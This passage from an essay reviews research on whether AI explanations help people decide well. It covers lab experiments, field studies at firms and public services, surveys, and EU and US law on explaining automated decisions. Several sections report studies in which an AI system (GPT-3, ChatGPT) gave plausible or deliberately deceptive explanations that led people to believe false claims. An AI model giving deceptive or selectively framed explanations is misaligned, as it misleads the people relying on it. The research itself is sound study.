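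People's behaviour did not match the trust they reported. When people had labelled a tweet correctly and the most accurate classifier got it wrong, they switched to its answer 36% of the time with faithful highlighting, 17% with random words highlighted and 6% with no highlighting. So the explanation that lowered stated trust seems to have made people more likely to follow errors. These percentages are uncertain because each person saw at most about one such error, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous.

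Differences between the tasks help explain why random words lowered trust in this study while random maps did not in Chu and colleagues' study. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive and see that the word "the" does not make it so. But people are bad at guessing ages, so a participant who sees a map that makes no sense may still have good reason to prefer the model's guess to her own.

### Explanations written by language models

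A language model can argue fluently that a claim is true or that it is false. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used this ability when they asked 300 people to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw an AI verdict on each claim, which was wrong for half of them, and could change their rating. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which might talk about cats when the claim was about people, and a third saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

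Depending on the claim, between 43% and 67% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it came without an explanation. Adding an implausible explanation made little difference on average, but a plausible one had a larger effect on most claims. The AI was wrong about five claims, and before seeing its advice the majority was right about three of them. The majority was still right about all three after seeing the verdict alone, but wrong about all three when the verdict came with a plausible explanation. People's stated trust in the AI was only weakly related to how far they moved, especially when the explanation was plausible. Sergeeva and colleagues observe that someone can distrust a system and still think its argument is good.

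Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, ran a larger experiment with 1,192 people. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. The feedback was either a label alone or a label with an explanation that GPT-3 wrote, and about half of it was deceptive. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

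Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is less convincing, because if people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation has less room to move them, however persuasive it is. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison in advance. At least one of their trivia items is also wrong. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item.

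People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were somewhat more likely to believe a deceptive explanation when the headline was false. Explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their conclusion did not follow from their claims, even if the claims were true. This offers little protection against newer models, which are much better than GPT-3 at writing logically valid arguments.

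Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's actual confidence.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older models. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they can see from a contradiction that something is wrong without consulting anything else.

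### Pooled results

Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people performed better with an explained model than with no model, but they found no effect of explanations when the comparison group also saw the model's predictions.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this gap.

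An average effect near zero may mean that explanations do nothing, or that some help and others harm. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the second is at least part of the reason, but a meta-analysis of overall accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Explanations would do more harm with a model that makes more mistakes than the one in the experiment.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

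Vasconcelos and colleagues think that explanations often fail because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. In their experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The path did not reduce overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and it made no clear difference in medium-sized ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because following a drawn line is much quicker than searching for a way out. The same path in words ("left, up, right") gave no such benefit. Overreliance fell to zero when the drawn path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, though only 15 people saw this version.

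People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, because checking was worth more. As a rough estimate, if the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an extra 10 cents on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. It is not irrational to follow the AI without checking when checking would earn only a fifth of a cent.

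Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on Bansal's study, argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the model's answer. This helps explain several of the other results. An argument about a logic question takes about as long to assess as the question itself. A heat map on an X-ray shows which parts of the image influenced the model, but the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

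None of this requires people to understand the model. The maze experiments had no model, since the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance. A participant who sees a line run through a wall knows that it does not justify the suggested exit, just as a mathematician can rely on a machine-checked proof without knowing how the AI found it. On this point the experiments support Esposito's view that people can use an explanation well without access to the machine. They also add a condition that her theory lacks, which is that the explanation must let people see when an answer is wrong.

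People have to act on many answers that they cannot yet check in this way. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's debt is 45% of her income, but no explanation will let him confirm that she will repay. Checking an answer also does not reveal the reasons for it, which a refused applicant wants to know.

Knowing something about the model may be more useful when an answer cannot be checked. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanations raised people's trust and sense of understanding, which partly accounted for an increase in overreliance. But participants who did better on a test of which inputs mattered to the model also made better decisions. This is a correlation, and people who are good at tests may also be good at decisions, but such knowledge plausibly helps. A loan officer who knows that the model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes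 can review their refusals more carefully, even though nothing in any one file proves that the model was wrong.

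## Studies of explanations at work and surveys of what people want from them

Employees know things about their work that participants in a half-hour experiment do not, and company records often show how employees' decisions turned out. Workplace studies are therefore a better test of whether people who know something about a model can tell when to overrule it.

### Employees who overruled the model they could follow

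*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they got recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, according to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

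The allocators accepted fewer recommendations from the moving average. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the moving average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

An allocator can easily dispute the moving average's recommendation because he can see how it was calculated. Suppose a shop sold 10 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 4 the week before that, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It predicts sales of 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.6, so it recommends sending eight. The allocator can see that most of the 7.6 comes from last week. If he thinks one large order inflated last week's sales, he will send fewer. The machine learning model might also recommend eight, but he would not know which part of its calculation to correct.

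DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of them decision-makers, to find out what had happened. Allocators often made up a story about how the moving average had arrived at a surprising number, then overruled it because of that story. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Knowing that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model also reassured the allocators when they had no way to question it.

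In the laboratory, people who felt they understood a model were usually more willing to trust it. At Tapestry, feeling that they understood a model made people more willing to reject it, and they accepted the one they knew they did not understand. A feeling of understanding can therefore raise or lower acceptance, depending on whether it reassures people or gives them something to object to.

Nobody tested how well the allocators understood either model. A three-week average is simple enough for most people to work out by hand, so some allocators who overruled it may have understood it but been wrong about the customers.

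The models also differed in more than transparency. The moving average was much cruder, and an allocator who knew that a promotion was about to start had good reason to distrust a model that ignored promotions. Allocators also couldn't rely on colleagues' reputations as a reason to trust it. To isolate the effect of transparency, a company would have to give everyone the same model and explain it to only some of them.

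Managers at Zara, another fashion company, reacted differently to clearer information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how these managers used a tool that recommended clearance prices. IESE Business School reports that managers deviated from the tool more when it gave them too many recommendations to check. After Zara made its feedback on their revenue easier to interpret, the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. But this feedback showed them the results of their own decisions and did not explain how the tool worked.

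### An explanation that contradicted what counsellors believed

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors have to judge whether each newly registered person is likely to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw the same model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw six features that had influenced the score, according to SHAP, while the 77 at the other three did not.

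The model tended to rate people with a college education as higher risk, but counsellors tended to lower those ratings. Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' belief about college education from these changes. They then took 5,728 cases in which the model predicted long-term unemployment and checked the final assessments against what had happened by December 2021. Counsellors who saw the explanation were right less often than those who saw none, by an estimated 3.5 percentage points when the explanation did not mention college education and 13.9 points when it did.

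Most of the extra harm came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating. Wan and colleagues think that the list drew counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagreed with and away from others that mattered. The explanation met Esposito's criterion because it gave counsellors something definite to object to. But it showed only that a college education had raised this person's score. To settle the disagreement, they would have needed to know why the model had learned this and whether it was usually right about graduates. The service gave them no feedback on the accuracy of their assessments.

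The researchers assigned whole centres rather than individual counsellors, so ordinary differences between the six centres could account for the 3.5 points. Those differences are less likely to explain the much larger gap, because that gap comes from comparing different cases within the same centres. The experiment also overlapped with the start of the Covid pandemic, which may have changed who found work. Wan and colleagues accept that in other circumstances the counsellors' beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot know in advance which situation it is in.

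A recommendation that conflicts with people's experience can put them off even when it comes without an explanation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes a study of drivers for a ride-sharing platform. The drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them if the advice did not match their experience of that place and time. An explanation may simply make such conflicts easier to notice.

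### When disagreement improves decisions

Someone who never overrules a model adds nothing to its accuracy. Suppose a person overrules a share k of a model's yes-or-no recommendations, and the model was wrong in a share q of those cases. This changes the accuracy of the final decisions by

k × (2q − 1).

Overruling therefore helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. If the model is right 80% of the time and she picks cases at random, it will be wrong in about 20% of them, so overruling 10% of the recommendations lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points. The job counsellors had to find the model's errors, and an explanation that highlighted college education seems to have led them to overrule the wrong cases.

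Loan evaluators have done better. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the algorithm disclosed its rationale. People and the algorithm got better results together than either did alone in all four conditions, including those without a rationale. The benefit was greater when evaluators noticed contradictions in what the algorithm did and used them to decide when to override it. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) adds that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically.

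In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a clearer benefit from explanations themselves. In their field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations. The combination led them to rethink their first judgments, reduced gender bias, and helped them notice correlations in the data that they had overlooked. Tian Lu worked on both lending experiments, so they are not fully independent, but together they are good evidence that explanations can help people at work.

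The kind of information people get about a model may matter more than the amount. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. For example, someone who predicts sales of 100 handbags when the algorithm predicts 60 might always settle on 80. This gives the algorithm too much weight when the person has valuable information of her own and too little when she does not. People got better at telling these situations apart when the researchers told them which inputs the algorithm used.

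This suggests that the allocators at Tapestry, who could already see the arithmetic of the moving average, would find a short explanation that it does not account for promotions more useful. They would then know when their own knowledge was worth adding and, by implication, when it was not.

### Fraud reviewers who became more confident but not more accurate

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that technical scores did not predict which Shapley attributions readers would find clear. They also measured whether the attributions improved decisions. Participants saw a model's risk score for each case, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short, automatically generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

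None of the eight versions of the attributions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Compared with seeing no explanation, the odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher. Confidence rose most with three of the versions, which increased the odds of a higher rating by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as consistent, but one version increased those odds by only 2%.

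Such a rise in confidence matters in a fraud department because a more confident analyst has less reason to ask a colleague or reopen a case. If the explanation hasn't also made her more likely to be right, it has led her to stop checking too early.

The accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out an effect from explanations. For several versions, the data are compatible with the explanation raising the odds of a correct decision by about 50%, which would take someone who is normally right 80% of the time to 86%. Participants' accuracy fell sharply as the model's score got further from the truth. This suggests that they relied heavily on the score, though these cases may also have been harder for anyone to judge.

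The experiment was closer to fraud work than to an online survey, but only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. These five worked faster on a typical case but were not significantly more accurate or confident than the others. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, while the rest concerned loans, incomes and health risks in pregnancy. Many participants already knew about machine learning and Shapley values, so inexperience with such charts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study did not follow anyone over months of use, during which analysts might learn what the charts are good for or stop looking at them.

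### Radiologists, data scientists and engineers

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, used observation and interviews to study how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital dealt with AI tools they could not follow. The tools' results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgment and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account in their final judgments, and they put effort into working out how the tool's findings related to their own. Those in the other two departments did not make this effort and did not use the results. Wan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that opacity can reduce trust by increasing uncertainty.

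Most of these radiologists ignored a tool because it was opaque, whereas the allocators at Tapestry followed a model they could not question. The reason may be what else each group had to rely on. A radiologist has her own reading of the scan and is responsible for the diagnosis, while an allocator has to guess what customers will buy, and those at Tapestry had colleagues who vouched for the model. But studies of one hospital and one fashion company are not enough to establish which of these differences matters.

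Specialists in machine learning have trouble with explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two tools to look for common problems in data and models. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Since one of the models was transparent, unfaithful explanations cannot account for all of the trouble. Using transparent models, as Rudin advises, removes the risk that an explanation is wrong about the model, but people can still misread a correct chart.

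Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most explanations went to engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models, rather than to the people the models affected. An engineer can test an attribution by changing the model or its data, while a refused applicant has to accept it untested. The interviews relied on what people said about their own organisations and took place before language models made it easy to turn an attribution into a letter for every customer.

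### What the public says it wants

Surveys ask people what they would want from a model, and many respondents have never knowingly received an explanation from one. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 people. In one, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only recommended them. Representative samples in the United States and Britain gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

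Another study varied the details of five uses of algorithms, such as distributing vaccines. People considered an explanation more important when the stakes were higher and when resources were scarce.

Participants did not have to give anything up when they made these ratings. When Nussberger and colleagues had people trade off explainability against accuracy, people prioritized accuracy, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had rated explanations as most important. The two results are compatible because higher stakes make both explainability and accuracy more valuable. A patient may badly want to know why an AI system recommends surgery and still choose the more reliable diagnosis if she cannot have both.

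The survey's wording limits what we can learn about explanation from the ratings. It defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions people can explain in non-technical terms, so that they can know and understand how it reaches them. This definition combines two things Esposito wants to keep apart, a usable reason and an account of how the machine works. Someone who answered "extremely important" may have wanted either. The forced choice also assumes a conflict between accuracy and transparency that, as Rudin argues, often does not exist.

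*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) reports a later survey experiment in which 468 people chose between more accurate and more transparent systems as if on behalf of an organisation. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Their choices were not affected by whether the description gave an accuracy rate or an error rate, or by whether they would have to be able to justify a decision.

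Medicine may have stood out because participants saw that a patient is less likely to want to dispute a decision than someone refused a loan. The same difference makes London's case for opaque models stronger in medicine than in lending. The stakes alone probably do not explain the result, since mistakes in all four fields can be serious.

Participants' choices in these surveys had no consequences for them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which choices affected people's pay. Among 744 workers, making the hiring algorithm transparent had surprisingly little effect on whether they preferred it to a human manager. They were more willing to accept an algorithm that ignored gender, with 59% choosing it compared with 47% otherwise. They seem to have cared more about whether the algorithm used their gender than about seeing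 how it worked.

Even people who say that explanations are important may not read them. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue from the psychology of information seeking that people look for an explanation when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. They may avoid one that is likely to contain bad news, or ignore it because they think they already know how the system works. If so, the illusion of understanding, which makes people overrate explanations they have read, can also stop them from opening one.

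People who read an explanation may be satisfied with one from which they learn little about how the decision was made. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments that compared explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of its purpose. Participants considered an explanation of the algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A bank could truthfully tell the woman that its model exists to protect customers from debts they cannot repay, and she might well find that fair even if the model refused people because of their postcodes.

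## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

The woman might be satisfied with a letter saying that the bank's model serves a good purpose, but a court probably would not be. Several laws specify what a company must tell people about automated decisions, and judges have decided whether particular explanations were good enough. Their rulings show what institutions with the power to demand more will accept when a model's full workings are secret or would be useless to the person who received them, though they are poor evidence of what people understand.

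### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

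Neither article mentions a right to an explanation, which appears only in the preamble. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore created no binding right to have a particular decision explained. It was also unclear whether Article 22 applied to credit agencies, which calculate a score and leave the decision to the lender. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

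### A refused phone contract in Austria

The CJEU considered explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

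In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused, because it thought the agency had done its duty, even though the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. This included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

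The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the agency's explanation was false. The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court asked the CJEU whether she was entitled to enough information to check an explanation, because without that information any company could give an incorrect one.

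### Why neither a formula nor a summary was enough

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex. To interpret "meaningful", the Court compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant, and the English and German ones can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation must be both relevant and intelligible.

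A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation on its own because it is not intelligible, and neither is a description of every step in the calculation, because it is not concise. So the expert's formula alone would not have satisfied CK's right, even though an engineer would consider it the most faithful explanation available.

Anyone could read the statement about equal weighting, but it did not tell CK which facts about her had lowered her score, or why she appeared to be both a very good risk and a bad one. The Court held that the agency had to explain how it had obtained the result it actually used, and that explaining the difference between the two results would count as meaningful information.

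The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if CK's data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the woman that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 35% of her income.

The judgment supports part of Esposito's position. The Court and Esposito both cite official guidance that companies need not disclose the full algorithm. But the words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, which Esposito's criterion of success does not. The second bank's letter about debt would break the law even if the woman could respond to it, because the bank had decided mostly by postcode.

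The Court confirmed that people can check whether the company holds correct data about them, but it did not say that they must be able to check the explanation itself. CK would have to trust the agency or persuade someone else to investigate. Data protection authorities can investigate, since the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

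A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance like this.

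A judge may therefore see the formula while CK sees only a summary of it. This gives CK a better reason to accept the summary than its plausibility, because someone outside the agency has been able to compare it with the formula. The judge may need an expert to make the comparison, as the Vienna court did. But this procedure starts only when a company objects to disclosure. A company that willingly sends a plausible but false letter has no reason to object, so nobody compares the letter with the model unless the recipient becomes suspicious or an authority investigates.

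### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A bank can avoid Article 22 if its staff make the decisions and do not rely too heavily on the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

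The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to a piece published by AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could still help a loan applicant whose loan officer considered a score but made the decision himself, since the applicant could ask what part the score played.

Whether anyone can use the right yet is less clear. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the exceptions. For uses such as credit scoring, the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties of the companies that make and use them, start on December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the exceptions, so it has formally applied since August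 2026.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before those rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts a private bank from Article 86 as long as it keeps its existing model largely unchanged. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR.

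### The liability proposal that failed

Esposito also relied on the AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022. Someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to show how a company's fault led to the harmful output. Under certain conditions, the directive would have let courts presume that link unless the company disproved it. Esposito took this to mean that the Commission was giving up on transparency and would, in practice, require convincing explanations instead.

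The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which treats software as a product, contains a similar presumption, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not refused loans.

Even as a proposal, it was weak support for Esposito's view. A presumption determines who has to prove what, and a company would have needed evidence to rebut the presumption, however convincing its explanation. The proposal would have spared victims from having to understand the machine partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

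### The reasons American lenders must give

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and Regulation B expressly rejects statements that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The placebic reason "your application did not meet our criteria" is therefore illegal.

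Using phrases from the regulation's sample form, the first bank might write:

> We cannot approve your loan application. Our principal reasons are delinquent past or present credit obligations with others and excessive obligations in relation to income. We used a report from the credit agency named below. You can ask the agency for a free copy and dispute anything in it that is wrong.

The full notice would also state that discrimination in lending is illegal and name the federal agency that supervises the bank. It is better than the bank's original letter because it mentions the late payment, and knowing about that might have stopped her from giving her brother bad advice. But it does not say how much less debt would have been enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

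The commentary is stricter about truth. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a false explanation breaks the law even if it sounds sensible. The lender also cannot leave out a principal reason. If the age of a car was one, the lender has to cite it, and the explanation is lawful even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The second bank would have to cite where the woman lives, and might then have to defend itself against a charge of discrimination.

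Even when its reasons must be true, the bank has some choice about which ones to give. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a scorecard. The bank can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The averages in this table are invented.

| Points | Debt | Late payments | Age of accounts |
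|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | −30 | −25 | +15 |
| Average for those who just passed | −25 | −20 | +27 |
| Average for all applicants | −12 | −5 | +20 |

Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on late payments (20 points) and then debt (18), which produces the notice above. Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is furthest behind on the age of her accounts (12 points), followed by debt and late payments (5 each). A careful bank would list all three reasons, but a less careful one might choose the comparison that suited it, much as a bank can choose the reference applicant for SHAP.

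In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position is that lenders must follow the rules even if their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form unless it accurately described their reason for the decision.

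Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the second in the same mass withdrawal. According to a summary of CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau withdrew the documents because its policy was generally not to issue guidance, and it did not question the content of any of them. The duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. A lender could now argue for a looser reading of that duty without contradicting the bureau's official guidance, but I find it hard to see how a lender could state its principal reasons without knowing what they were.

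### Esposito's case for ambiguity

The Vienna dispute suggests that explanations of algorithms are too vague. Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, worries that systems that produce legal arguments may not be vague enough. Judges must justify their decisions with legal reasons, but they do not have to describe the thoughts that led to those decisions. An opaque algorithm could in principle do the same, so its opacity does not concern Esposito.

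Esposito worries that algorithmic explanations lack the ambiguity that legal reasons need. A statute's text stays the same while the cases differ, so judges and lawyers have to interpret it, and others can contest a ruling by arguing that the words support another reasonable reading. Esposito holds that an algorithm offers only a series of formal steps. A lawyer could look for an error in the steps but would have no interpretation to dispute. The machine therefore explains "too much, and too precisely", and if courts found such explanations convincing, the law could lose some of its independence.

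This fits the rule-based systems Esposito had in mind better than today's language models, which can easily generate arguments for several readings of a statute. Lawyers can also challenge an argument regardless of who or what wrote it. If a program's draft relies on a narrow reading of "income", opposing counsel can defend a broader one without asking what the program meant.

Ambiguity about a rule is different from vagueness about the facts. People can reasonably disagree about what "excessive obligations" covers, so the woman could argue that a student loan with no payments due should not count. But she can make this argument only if she knows that the bank counted the loan. CK could not argue about the weight of any particular fact because the agency had not told her which facts mattered. Esposito's defence of ambiguity is sound for the meaning of legal terms, but it does not justify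 companies being vague about what their models did.

### When the explainer is an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues object to legal reliance on post hoc explanations. A bank that refuses an applicant has interests opposed to the applicant's, so it may prefer an explanation that discourages complaints, whereas an engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants an accurate one. Because different methods and settings produce different explanations of the same decision, the bank can choose among them, and the applicant has no way to show that its choice was wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot achieve the transparency the law is meant to provide, and that other mechanisms can often serve the law's aims better.

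The American rules allow a choice between two approved comparisons, which shows how this could happen without any false statement. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data would allow something similar, since a bank whose model penalises both debt and postcode could truthfully mention only debt. The Court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied should prevent this, but only if someone who can run the model checks the explanation for omissions. A regulator could also fix the comparison in advance, so the bank could not choose it after seeing the result.

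Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that explainability, in its current form, should not be a legal requirement. They think post hoc explanations often fail to help people plan, to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or to justify moral and legal judgments such as blame. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" because a separate process makes up the reasons afterwards. Where reasons matter, they would prefer that lawmakers consider transparent models and openly accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

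Their criticism, like Rudin's, has less force against a counterfactual obtained by running the bank's own model. But even a true counterfactual may be a poor guide to planning, because it describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the bank retrains the model while the woman is paying off her credit card, she may reach the target and still be refused. The CJEU required companies to give an accurate account of a past decision, but not to decide future applications the same way.

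### What the recipient has to understand

These laws do not require a refused applicant to understand the model. CK's right under the GDPR concerns how the agency used her own data, and even a perfect explanation of that might not let her predict anyone else's score. The CJEU considers the main purpose of this right to be letting her contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Vredenburgh's moral argument for explanations has a similar basis. The American rules require less than the GDPR, since a true reason can satisfy them even if the applicant cannot see its relevance.

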